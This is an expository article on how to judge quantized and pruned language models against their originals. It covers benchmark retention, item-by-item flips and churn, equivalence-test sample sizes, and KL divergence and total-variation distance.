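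Much also depends on how carefully the model is compressed. An earlier study had found that the 405B model scored 10 points lower on V2 in INT8 than in FP8, a gap that Kurtić and colleagues cut to 0.7 points through better tuning. At 70B, their own basic INT8 recipe caused a noticeable drop until they added SmoothQuant, a method that transfers some of the difficulty of rounding from the activations to the weights. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% of questions correctly at 16 bits, 92.1% at 4 bits and only 65.1% under one 8-bit scheme. A short benchmark would have caught that failure, which anyone assuming that 8 bits are always safe would have missed.

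### Other methods and other abilities

UniComp, by Von Rad and colleagues, is a broader study that covers seven compression techniques and over 40 datasets. Its main tests use Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, a similar-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers score each build on performance, reliability and efficiency. The table shows the percentage of the original's performance that each build kept, with Llama first and Qwen second.

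| Method | Knowledge | Multilingual and cultural | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 100 / 99 | 96 / 100 | 87 / 95 | 100 / 100 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 100 / 99 | 90 / 96 | 81 / 99 | 89 / 91 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit weights and activations | 97 / 100 | 82 / 92 | 88 / 97 | 96 / 96 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights pruned | 86 / 93 | 74 / 94 | 48 / 76 | 88 / 69 |
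| Wanda, half the weights pruned | 84 / 90 | 68 / 93 | 40 / 79 | 73 / 84 |
| Pruning then distillation (Minitron-Width / Low-Rank Clone) | 95 / 92 | 65 / 94 | 61 / 57 | 45 / 91 |

Knowledge held up best almost everywhere. The distilled Llama kept 95% of its knowledge score but less than half of its ability to follow instructions, so a developer who tested only knowledge would have badly overestimated it. The "multilingual and cultural" column needs some care because half of it is a test of social bias. SmoothQuant's 82 for Llama averages 92% retention on a multilingual exam and 72% on the bias test.

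Quantization did much better than the other approaches, but not as well as in the Red Hat study. There, Kurtić and colleagues' 4-bit GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.9% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, against the original's 82.8%. Von Rad and colleagues compressed the same model with the same method and measured a fall from 76.8% to 71.6%. They used default settings, whereas the Red Hat team carefully chose its calibration text and rounding ranges. This tuning is the most likely cause of the gap, though the two groups also prompted the model differently, which may explain part of it. Most builds come from people who use default settings, so the more favourable results may not apply to those builds.

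Pruning did the most damage to reasoning. When Wanda removed half of Llama's weights, the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 76.8% to 19.5%. With the stricter 2:4 pattern, it fell to 4.4%. Changing the calibration text can recover some of the lost accuracy. When von Rad and colleagues replaced ordinary web text with maths and science problems, the Llama model pruned with SparseGPT improved from 36.9% to 55% on GSM8K. Their new calibration set drew on GSM8K itself, so some of the gain may not carry over to other maths. The same change did not significantly improve quantized models. Von Rad and colleagues suspect that knowledge survives best because of Goodhart's law, since the field usually tests models with knowledge exams.

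The efficiency results also favour quantization. Scattered pruning left the Llama file at 15 gigabytes and hardly changed the model's speed, while quantizing the weights to 4 bits took 10 to 17 minutes and shrank the file to 5.4 gigabytes. The distilled models were the fastest, with almost twice the original's throughput in one case, but took an estimated 120 to 140 hours to make. Their scores also depended on what was removed. After distillation, Minitron-Depth, which had lost half its layers, scored 30% on GSM8K, while Minitron-Width, whose layers were narrowed instead, scored 52%.

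Von Rad and colleagues ranked 17 combinations of model and method by retained performance and then by retained reliability. The two rankings agreed closely on truthfulness, robustness and ethics, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). For safety, which here means refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, the correlation was −0.04. The correlations for fairness and privacy were 0.36 and 0.33. Neither is statistically significant, but with only 17 points a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so a weak link may well exist.

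Someone who trusts benchmarks can reply that safety tests are benchmarks too, and that a broad suite should include them. That seems right, but if good scores on one group of tests don't predict good scores on another, the developer has to run both, which somewhat weakens the argument from cost.

### What else would fit in the same memory

Many people who use a compressed model could never have run the original. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the weights of Qwen3-32B take 61 gigabytes at 16 bits and 18 at 4 bits. For someone with 24 gigabytes of memory, the alternative to the 4-bit build is a smaller model, such as Qwen3-8B, which takes 15 gigabytes uncompressed. This person needs to know which of the two does the job better, and task scores measure that directly. It doesn't matter to them how closely the 4-bit build resembles a model they can't run.

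Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022) provided the classic evidence for this argument in *The case for 4-bit precision*. They ran over 35,000 experiments on models from 19 million to 176 billion parameters and compared models with the same total number of bits, such as a 60-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and a 30-billion-parameter model at 8. Average accuracy on four language tasks rose steadily as precision fell from 16 bits to 4 and the number of parameters increased to keep the total the same. The trend reversed at 3 bits. They recommended always using 4 bits and changing the number of parameters to make a model larger or smaller.

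They also found a correlation of −0.94 between perplexity and accuracy and concluded that perplexity was sufficient for evaluation. But their models differ in size by a factor of more than 9,000, and larger models do better on both measures, which is enough to produce a high correlation. The correlation therefore doesn't show that perplexity can rank two builds of the same model.

Kim and colleagues repeated the equal-memory comparison on the Qwen3 family, with models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. These models reason at length before answering, and the computer must store a record of everything written so far, called the KV cache. For a 4-bit Qwen3-4B, the weights take 2.5 gigabytes and the cache for a 32,000-token answer takes another 4.4, so halving the size of the weights saves a smaller share of the total memory than it would for a short answer. 4-bit weights were still generally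 the best use of memory on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but not on AIME25, a mathematics competition. On AIME25, the 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits beat the 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, although the two take up about the same memory. The 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits also did worse than the 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, which takes up less memory.

On programming tasks, by contrast, larger models with heavier rounding outperformed smaller 16-bit models. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that two 32-billion-parameter models rounded to 3 bits beat a 16-bit model with 7 billion parameters by around 17 points on LiveCodeBench, though all were about 14.5 gigabytes in size. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a 4-bit model with 9 billion parameters completed 80.0% of the tasks,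 against 81.3% for its 16-bit version. It also outperformed a 16-bit model with 4 billion parameters, whose file was larger. The paper leaves open whether rounding to 4 bits damaged any ability its tasks did not require. These comparisons differ in task, model family and rounding method, so they don't show exactly why the ranking changes.

With very small models, rounding to 4 bits can lose more accuracy than the saved computing time can win back, even on multiple-choice questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) used the time saved by rounding to ask each question twice, with the answer options in a different order. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, two passes at 8 bits beat one pass at 16 bits by 3.0 points with nearly the same amount of computing, but two passes at 4 bits scored 8.3 points lower than one pass at 8 bits.

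A third option is to let a smaller model try several times. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, gave a 16-bit coding model with 7 billion parameters eight attempts at each problem and used a few visible tests to pick one answer. The smaller model matched a 32-billion-parameter model's single attempt on one benchmark (77.8% against 77.9%) and beat it on three others, using less than a quarter of the memory. The method works only where there is a way to identify a correct answer, such as running tests on code.

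The best precision can be even lower when models learn to work with rounded weights during training. For such models, *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) found that the best use of a fixed memory budget was the lowest stable precision with as many parameters as would fit. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that the best precision falls with more training. Both papers base these conclusions on training loss, so they don't show which abilities survive.

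The argument from alternatives therefore justifies choosing a model by its scores on the task at hand, but not a general preference for 4-bit models. It also helps only users who don't expect the compressed model to behave like the original. Someone who picks the 4-bit version because the original passed a safety review is assuming that the two behave alike, and comparing models that use equal memory doesn't test that.

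### Where reasoning models start to lose accuracy

Long chains of reasoning should be a hard test for a compressed model, since a small early error can spoil everything after it. Liu and colleagues tested compressed models on such reasoning, using models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, most of them distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the average number of points that the smallest model and one of the larger ones lost across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming, using the best compression method for each setting.

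| What is rounded | 1.5B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, activations and cache to 8 bits | under 1 | under 1 |
| Weights only, to 4 bits | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Weights only, to 3 bits | over 10 | over 3 |
| Weights, activations and cache to 4 bits | over 10 | 2.3 |

Serious losses begin at 3-bit weights or 4-bit activations, and they are largest in small models. Aggressive rounding also made the small models write longer answers, which uses up some of the time the rounding was meant to save.

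Liu and colleagues conclude that compression hurts accuracy more on harder tasks. With everything at 4 bits, the 32B model lost 4.2 points on AIME-120 (120 competition problems), 1.4 on the easier MATH-500 and nothing on GSM8K. The AIME-120 loss is only five problems, well within the range of chance. The Red Hat results on the same family of distilled models are better evidence, because they average 20 answers to every question. With 4-bit weights, all six models lost accuracy on both AIME 2024 (by 0.7 to 5.5 points) and GPQA-Diamond. On MATH-500, five of the six stayed within half a point of the original. The losses on hard problems are small but too consistent to be noise, and they appear at 4 bits, where average scores still look almost unchanged.

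How a model learned to reason may also affect how much accuracy it loses when compressed. At 3 bits, QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward), lost 15 points on AIME-120, while a distilled model of the same size lost 10. This is only one pair of models, but reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training, so a larger test would be worthwhile.

### How far the evidence reaches

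On this view, a developer can release a quantized build based on a broad benchmark suite alone if the method is well tuned, the original model has about 7 billion parameters or more, and the build keeps either 8 bits for weights and activations or 4 bits for weights with 16-bit activations. Within those limits, the evidence supports an expected loss of about 1% or less at 8 bits and 1% to 3% at 4 bits, with somewhat more on competition mathematics. This evidence comes mainly from Llama and Qwen models and from English exams, code, chat and long documents.

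The same evidence counts against extending the view to 3-bit weights, to 4-bit activations without further training, to pruning half the weights, or to pruning followed by distillation. It also counts against extending it to very small models, since von Rad and colleagues found that reasoning models in the 0.6 to 1.7 billion range could lose up to 30% of their GSM8K score when quantized. There is little evidence for languages other than English, as Kurtić and colleagues acknowledge, and little for mixtures of experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, lost only a point on the Finnish health records at 4 bits, but von Rad and colleagues found that quantization preserved perplexity less well in mixtures of experts than in ordinary models.

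## The case for comparing models item by item

Two models with the same accuracy can get different questions right. Critics of average scores therefore want developers to compare the original model and the compressed build item by item and count every answer that changes. Their objection applies even to builds with excellent benchmark results, because many new correct answers may have offset many new errors, leaving the score steady.

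A flip is a test item that the original got right and the build gets wrong, or the reverse. Churn is the share of items that flip. If *b* is the share that go from right to wrong and *c* the share that go from wrong to right, then

$$\text{net change in accuracy} = c - b, \qquad \text{churn} = b + c .$$

Suppose the original model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, and the build gets 15 of those wrong but correctly answers 15 that the original missed. Both score 75, so the net change is zero, but the churn is 30%. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) show that if both models have accuracy α, the share of items both get right can be anywhere from max(0, 2α − 1) to α. At 60% accuracy, that share can range from 20% to 60%, so the churn can range from zero to 80%.

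### Stable accuracy, changing answers

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) introduced flips as a way to judge compressed language models. Its experiments mainly used chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion parameters. In the main comparison of six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks, accuracy moved by no more than 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations caused almost no flips. Larger models flipped less, though Llama-2-70B still flipped on 3% to 8% of items at 4 bits.

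Pruning gave similar results. As the team removed the last layers of Llama-2-13B one by one, accuracy on the MMLU exam barely changed at first, but the number of flips grew almost linearly. This count excludes items where the compressed model swaps one wrong answer for another. Including them would raise the multiple-choice figures by 20% to 40%.

Gains and losses nearly cancel, which is surprising because a right answer on a four-option question can go wrong in three ways, while a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the model's margin, the gap in probability between its two most probable options. Rounding shifts all the probabilities slightly, so it mostly changes answers with a small margin, and these are more often wrong. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit version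 changed 5.0% of the original model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

On a test where the original scores 60%, those rates would turn 3.0% of all items from right to wrong and change the answer on another 5.3% that were already wrong. If half of the changed wrong answers became right, the build would gain 2.6 points and lose 3.0, a net loss of 0.4. Random guessing would correct only one in three, but half may be reasonable because the correct option is often the model's second choice.

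Perplexity can hide changes in the same way. If a build raises the log-probability of some tokens and lowers that of others by the same total, its perplexity stays the same. Dutta and colleagues plotted the changes for four quantization schemes and found that they looked roughly like symmetric noise, though they call this only an analogy.

### Do flips predict worse conversation?

A flip on a multiple-choice exam may not matter to someone who uses the model to write. To test this, Dutta and colleagues ran their builds on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, with GPT-4 grading the answers out of 10. Llama-2-70B scored 7.43 at 16 bits, and its six builds scored between 6.80 and 7.23. Yi-34B scored 7.39, and its five builds scored between 7.05 and 7.34. Among the larger models, builds with more MMLU flips tended to lose more points on MT-Bench.

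This evidence is weaker than it looks. Two builds of Llama-2-13B scored about 0.3 points higher than their original, which the team attributes to noise in the grading. Many of the losses in the larger models are no bigger than that. The team also compares all the builds of a model with a single score for the original, so if that score were high by chance, every build would look worse.

The researchers also read Llama-2-70B's answers themselves and found those from the 4-bit build clearly worse. It failed to begin a story with the sentence it was given, and when told to include only books published after 1980, it listed some from 1954. Their ten examples came from about 30 prompts with similar problems, and they acknowledge that their reading was subjective. Later builds look better. For example, Kurtić and colleagues' 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-70B nearly matched the original on difficult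 chat prompts. Flips show that behaviour has changed, but the effect on conversation quality has to be measured separately.

### Churn in 1,707 published comparisons

The largest count of flips comes from *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, a preprint by Amogh Singh of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Singh gathered published item-by-item results for 1,707 pairs of a compressed model and a task. The original models ranged from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. Singh counted an item only if the original and compressed models had received exactly the same prompt. In 36 further cases, a public leaderboard had tested the two models on entirely different questions, so they could not be compared item by item. Nobody could have seen this from the accuracy figures.

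The median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net change in accuracy of 2.2 points. In 145 pairs the build had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and the median churn among these was 7.2%. The most extreme of these pairs involved a 4-bit build of a 7-billion-parameter model, tested on 198 geography questions. The build got 34 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 34 right that the original had got wrong. A developer could truthfully have reported no change in accuracy, although a third of the results had changed.

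The ratio of five depends partly on how small these tests are. Of the 1,707 pairs, 1,311 cover a single MMLU subject. On a 200-question test, 12% churn means 24 flips. If each flip were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the typical net change would be about 1.7 points even for a build with no real loss of accuracy, and gains would equal losses 16% of the time. On MMLU's full 14,042 questions, the typical net change would shrink to about 0.2 points, and churn would be about 60 times that. Churn doesn't shrink as the test grows, so it is more useful than net change for comparing studies.

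Singh's data fall into two groups.

| | Hobbyists' builds of 2023-era models | Red Hat's builds of Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of model and task | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median churn | 0.137 | 0.048 |
| Median net change | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Detectably different | 26.5% | 6.1% |

Churn and net change both fell by a factor of about 2.9 from the older pairs to the 309 Red Hat pairs, which Singh takes as a real improvement in compression. Some of it probably is, but the two groups also differ in model size and have no benchmark in common. The Red Hat pairs are on BBH, GPQA, MATH, MuSR, IFEval and MMLU-Pro, while the older pairs are on MMLU, GSM8K and three other tests. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the fall came from better methods.

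The collection is not a random sample. A hobbyist's build appears only if someone submitted both it and its original to the leaderboard, and Red Hat tested its own products. Singh presents the collection as a record of the evidence in circulation. He fixed his rules before computing the results and published the data. A later check against the raw files showed that his software had dropped hundreds of valid pairs without warning, and correcting this raised the total from 1,155 to 1,707.

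### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

For most pairs in the table, the test was too small to show whether the build was equivalent or different. A developer who finds no difference in such a test may misread the result as showing that none exists.

McNemar's test is the usual test for paired right-or-wrong results. It ignores the items that didn't flip and measures whether the flips lean one way more than coin tosses would. Suppose a build breaks 7 answers out of 100 and fixes 3. Ten coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 34% of the time, so the difference isn't significant. But the build scored 4 points lower, and a 90% confidence interval for its true change runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 1, so the result doesn't rule out serious damage. With few enough items, almost any build would show no significant difference.

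An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by requiring the developer to show that the true difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. This equivalence margin is the largest difference that will count as immaterial. The standard procedure, TOST (two one-sided tests), uses one test to rule out a loss as large as the margin and another to rule out a gain that large, each with a 5% risk of error. Both succeed when the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. A small test gives a wide interval, so it now makes equivalence harder for the developer to show.

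### How many items an equivalence test takes

The number follows from the flips. For each item *i*, let *dᵢ* be −1 if the build breaks the answer, +1 if it fixes it and 0 if nothing changes. The average of the *dᵢ* is the net change in accuracy. The square *dᵢ*² equals 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, so its average is the churn *p*. With a true net change of δ, the variance of *dᵢ* is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(d_i) = p - \delta^2 ,$$

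which is simply *p* when the build is truly as accurate as the original. Over *n* independent items the standard error of the net change is √(*p*/*n*).

Each one-sided test needs the observed change to stay 1.645 standard errors inside the margin *m*. To leave room for bad luck, the planner adds 0.842 standard errors, which a normally distributed result exceeds in a given direction only 20% of the time. Setting *m* equal to the sum of the two and solving for *n* gives

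$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p}}{m}\right)^{2} \approx \frac{6.18\,p}{m^2} .$$

The median churn for MMLU in Singh's collection is 0.14. At that churn, a margin of 2 points requires *n* = 6.18 × 0.14 / 0.02², or 2,164 items using unrounded constants. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples this to 8,656, because the formula divides by the square of the margin.

Singh describes these as the sizes needed for an 80% chance of success, but the 80% applies to each one-sided test separately. Both tests have to succeed, and random error in either direction can make one fail. For a build with no true difference, 2,164 items give only about a 60% chance that both succeed. To reach 80%, the 0.842 has to become 1.282, which raises the constant from 6.18 to 8.56. The table shows both versions.

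| Churn | 2 points, Singh's formula | 1 point, Singh's formula | 2 points, 80% for both tests | 1 point, 80% for both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.048 (median Red Hat build) | 742 | 2,968 | 1,028 | 4,111 |
| 0.14 (median MMLU comparison) | 2,164 | 8,656 | 2,998 | 11,990 |

All of these figures assume that the build has lost nothing. If it is 1 point worse, a 2-point margin leaves only 1 point of room, and the test needs about 8,700 items at 0.14 churn. A test suite should be large enough to allow for such a loss.

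Testing both models on the same items still greatly reduces the number of items needed. If a developer treated the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions, the variance would be 2*a*(1 − *a*) for accuracy *a*, regardless of churn, and Singh's formula would require 7,727 MMLU items instead of 2,164. Most of the randomness in a benchmark score comes from which questions are on the test, and using the same questions for both models removes that randomness from the comparison.

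Accuracy doesn't appear in the paired formula, so a harder benchmark doesn't automatically need more items. Two models that each score 50% by getting exactly the same questions right have no churn, and their comparison has no sampling error. Singh illustrates this with GPQA, a set of hard science questions, which needs only 749 items at a 2-point margin because its median churn is 0.048. However, the GPQA results all come from Red Hat's builds and the MMLU results all come from older ones, so the builds may account for much of the gap between the two benchmarks.

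Difficulty can still matter indirectly. Dutta and colleagues tested the same builds on different benchmarks and generally found more flips on the harder ones. One 4-bit scheme flipped 8% to 16% of items on MMLU, compared with 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. So a developer can't take the right sample size from someone else's table and should measure the flip rate on their own build.

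### What developers report

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* audits 16 claims, from research papers, official model pages and software documentation, that a compressed model matches its original. None of the 16 was based on a margin, set in advance, for how large a difference would still count as a match. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number measured afterwards. None came with item-by-item results for the tasks behind it, although three came with such results for other tasks.

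Five claims couldn't be assessed numerically. For two of them, the main evidence was a chart from which readers couldn't extract figures. Another concerned image captions, which an automatic metric scores on a scale, so the right-or-wrong formula doesn't apply.

No source reported its churn, so Singh estimated it from similar builds in his collection. By those estimates, 10 of the 11 remaining claims had enough items for a 2-point margin, and they would still have enough with the larger constant of 8.56. The paper that introduced GPTQ fell short, with 1,838 items against an estimated requirement of 2,010, but a slightly lower churn estimate would have brought the requirement within its total. The audit therefore gives little reason to think that published evaluations are too small. Its main finding is that outsiders can't check them, which developers could fix by publishing a file of a few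 megabytes.

Singh's results call for some caution. Many of the item counts pool several benchmarks, and a pooled test can show that average accuracy is equivalent without showing it for any one ability. Singh used language models to extract the claims and settled disagreements himself, with no second human reader. At one stage he reported four undersized claims because he had treated each developer's measured result as a margin, but he later withdrew that figure. Sixteen claims are too few to show how common these habits are.

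### Choosing between two builds

A developer who has decided to use 4 bits still has to choose a method, and small differences in score are especially unreliable for making that choice. Singh compared GPTQ with AWQ on four models and two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K. For each combination, he made five builds per method, changing only the seed, the number that selects the random sample of web text used as calibration data. Both methods used the same sample for each seed.

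The better method changed with the seed in 5 of the 8 combinations. With Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, AWQ scored 1.4 to 4.7 points higher than GPTQ with four of the seeds and 1.8 points lower with the fifth. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the averages differed by only 0.58 points, yet 17.7% of items flipped between the two methods. At that flip rate, Singh's formula requires 2,730 items to show equivalence within 2 points, and he had run 1,000.

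The two reversals on MMLU are the most convincing, because that test has 14,042 questions and so a small sampling error. The three on GSM8K are less certain. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a difference was about 1.4 points, and some of the reversals involve differences well below that. Averaging over seeds makes the ranking much more stable. When Singh resampled the seeds and questions, the ranking by five-seed average stayed the same in more than 95% of resamples for 6 of the 8 combinations, though five seeds is a small sample for this calculation.

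This seems to contradict Paglieri and colleagues, who found that calibration text hardly affects newer models. Singh argues that both results can be true, because a score can be steady enough for most purposes and still vary by more than the gap between two good methods. That explanation fits Qwen2.5-7B, whose MMLU score varied by at most 1.6 points under either method. It fits Llama-3.2-3B poorly, because that model's score varied by 6.4 points under GPTQ. This may be because Llama-3.2-3B is smaller than any model that Paglieri and colleagues tested, but an effect this large deserves independent replication.

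### Flips that compression did not cause

Changes in scoring also produce flips. Singh tested an uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 GSM8K questions and scored the same output under two rules for finding the final answer. The strict rule rejected answers with a dollar sign, such as "$18". The more tolerant rule raised the score from 0.232 to 0.566.

Smaller changes in set-up also matter. On 200 GSM8K questions, turning off the template that formats a prompt as a chat flipped 32% of a model's items, more than the 28.7% that its 4-bit builds flipped on average. These figures come from one small model, but they show why the original and the build have to run under identical settings.

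Rababah and colleagues' results probably show what happens when the original and compressed models are scored differently. Their Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.1% to 64.2% on the ARC science exam at 8 bits, then stayed at about 64% down to 3 bits. Rounding to 8 bits rarely lowers a score that much, and rounding further would normally lower it more. A scoring difference would also undermine their best-known example, in which Vicuna-7B scored 52% on WinoGrande both before and after quantization, but only 29.4% of items were right both times. These figures imply that about 45% of items changed between right and wrong. But WinoGrande questions have two options, so 52% is barely better than guessing, and two independent guessers would disagree about half the time.

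### When a flip matters

The main objection is that many flips are harmless because the original model was nearly tied between two answers. If it gives one option 41% and another 40%, a tiny disturbance will swap them, and so might a small change to the prompt. The user loses little, because the original had no firm answer to preserve. Dutta and colleagues' own account of small margins supports this objection.

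In *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) removed a run of layers from Llama-2-7B and tested the pruned model on RACE-H, a reading exam with 3,498 questions. The pruned model got 305 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 353 right that the original had got wrong. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 35.5% to 36.9%, even though 18.8% of the items flipped. The original had been somewhat less certain about those items. The spread of its scores across the answer options was on average 8% to 22% smaller than for items that stayed the same.

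Chen and colleagues conclude instead that some of the pruned model's correct answers are lucky guesses, so accuracy overstates its ability. They propose a "stability" score that counts the items whose result didn't change and gives more weight to those on which the original model was confident. The idea is sensible, but the weights have almost no effect at the values reported for RACE-H. Each weight is *e* raised to the spread, and the spreads are around 0.001, so every item gets a weight of about 1.001 and the score is practically the same as 1 minus the churn.

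When a compressed model's accuracy stays close to the original's, whether its changed answers matter depends on the use. A student who wants help with random trivia questions cares about the share of right answers and can ignore changes that leave that share the same. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy may be enough when the real task closely resembles the benchmark. Changed answers also matter little to someone who never used the original model.

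Comparing models item by item matters more when people rely on particular answers. If a bank replaces the model it uses to sort loan applications with a 4-bit build, borderline applications are the most likely to flip, and they're also the ones where an applicant may ask why the decision changed. Equal accuracy doesn't help a person whose correct approval became a refusal. Similarly, if a hospital has checked the original model's answers to 500 common questions, someone has to check again if any of those answers flip. Gains also don't cancel losses when some errors do more harm than others, as when a model newly gets a football question right but a patient's dose wrong.

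Near-ties also matter more in long answers, where one early swap can change everything that follows. On GSM8K, which requires several steps of reasoning, Dutta and colleagues found flips on 12% to 30% of items even with large models, compared with 2% to 4% on TriviaQA, which asks for short facts.

Churn can also miss changes, since it records only whether an answer switched between right and wrong. If compression lowers the probability of a correct answer from 95% to 51%, churn records nothing, but a drop from 51% to 49% counts as a full flip. Churn also counts newly corrected answers the same as new errors. A developer who has the original model's probabilities can at least separate flips on near-ties from flips on items where the original was confident. The flips on confident items are worth reading first.

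## The case for measuring distance from the original model

Churn misses some changes in confidence, so some developers compare each compressed model's probabilities with the original's and prefer the build whose predictions are closest. They run both models over the same text and measure how much their next-token probabilities differ at each position. The original's predictions serve as the reference, so nobody has to write an answer key and the text can be anything, including contracts or customer messages that resemble no benchmark.

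Unsloth, which publishes quantized versions of popular models, recommends KL divergence, a standard measure of distance from the original model, as "one of the gold standards for reporting quantization errors". *G²PTQ* (2026), which presents a quantization method, argues that benchmark scores are often too noisy to show the small losses at 4 bits. This is a fair point, because at 12% churn a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.1 points, as large as the whole loss in many 4-bit builds. Two hundred pages of text, by contrast, give a distance averaged over more than 100,000 tokens.

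The measurement also takes little compute, since each model processes the text once and generates nothing. The main requirement is storage for the original's predictions. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B chooses among 248,320 tokens, so storing all their probabilities takes about 485 kilobytes per position. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes storing only the 60 most likely tokens, which takes 480 bytes per position. For a million positions, this cuts the storage from about 500 gigabytes to under half a gigabyte. The developer can then compare any number of builds without running the original again.

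### KL divergence and total variation

Write *p*(*v*) for the probability that the original gives to token *v* at some position, and *q*(*v*) for the probability that the build gives it. The two usual distances are

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)| .$$

For each token, KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio of the original model's probability to the compressed model's, weights it by the original's probability, and adds up the results. Total variation (TV) adds up the absolute differences between the two probabilities and halves the sum, because any probability removed from one token is added to others and would otherwise count twice. Both measures are zero when the models assign identical probabilities. TV can't exceed 1, while KL has no upper limit. For a whole text, developers average either measure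 over all positions.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Token | Original, *p* | Build, *q* | Absolute difference | *p* log(*p*/*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | +0.112 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.046 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.045 |

The total variation is half of 0.20, or 0.10, so a tenth of the probability has moved. The KL divergence is 0.112 − 0.046 − 0.045 = 0.021. Token A is still the most likely, so a model that always picks its top token would still choose it.

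Both sums should run over the whole vocabulary, as in *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), which evaluates quantized models using total variation and a measure related to KL. Multiple-choice tests often compare only the probabilities of the listed options. If the original model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and a build gives each option a tenth of its original probability, A still ranks first and the test score doesn't change. But the build has moved 90% of its probability to tokens that aren't options, so total variation over the whole vocabulary is 0.9.

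### Why near-ties flip first

Token A in the table leads token B by 0.20. For B to overtake A, the probability A loses plus the probability B gains must be at least 0.20. Neither amount can exceed the total variation, so the total variation must be at least half the gap, or 0.10. The build in the table moved exactly that much, but half of it went to C, so A kept its lead. If A had led by only 0.01, a total variation of 0.005 could have been enough. Felicio proves this rule in general and finds no exception among 2.76 million token flips (positions where the most likely next token changed).

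Token flips should therefore occur where the original model's leading tokens were nearly tied, and they mostly do. When the KL divergence was below 0.25, a median of 87% of token flips in Felicio's data were swaps between the two leading tokens. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reward models, which score answers so that training can favour the better ones. In these models, a flip means that the quantized version scores the other answer of a pair higher. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of flips occurred where the original's lead was less than twice the typical size of the rounding noise. Models used as judges were less predictable. For one small 4-bit judge, random noise was expected to flip 23.6% of decisions, but 37.6% flipped, including some where the original's lead was three to five times the noise.

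The number of near-ties depends heavily on the text. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed a model with 421 million parameters that reads a text and picks one of several named options. The top option was less than 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up on 4% of items like those in the model's training, but on 59% of questions from public benchmarks, which were unfamiliar to it. The same 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of decisions on the familiar items and 21.4% on the unfamiliar ones. A developer who measures distance only on familiar text may badly underestimate how many decisions will change elsewhere.

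### Why token flips grow with the square root of KL

If the build in the three-token example had moved only half as far from the original, its probabilities would be 0.45, 0.325 and 0.225. Total variation would halve, from 0.10 to 0.05, but KL would fall to about a quarter, from 0.021 to 0.005. Each of the three terms in the KL sum shrinks by roughly half, but the terms nearly cancel, and their sum shrinks faster than they do. KL is at its minimum, zero, when the models agree, so a small step away from agreement raises it by roughly the square of the step.

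Token flips behave differently. Suppose compression shifts each token's raw score by a small amount of about ε. The gap between the two leading tokens then also shifts by about ε, and a token flip occurs only if the gap was smaller than the shift and the shift went the wrong way. If small gaps are spread fairly evenly, doubling ε doubles the number of positions with a small enough gap. The token flip rate therefore grows in proportion to ε, while KL grows in proportion to ε². Combining the two gives

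$$\text{token flip rate} \approx \kappa\,\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} ,$$

where κ depends on the model and the text. A build with a quarter of the KL has about half the token flips, so an improvement stated in KL sounds bigger than it is. When Google trained its Gemma-3 models to tolerate 4-bit rounding, KL fell to between 29% and 57% of its level under ordinary rounding, but by Felicio's count token flips fell only to between 55% and 77%.

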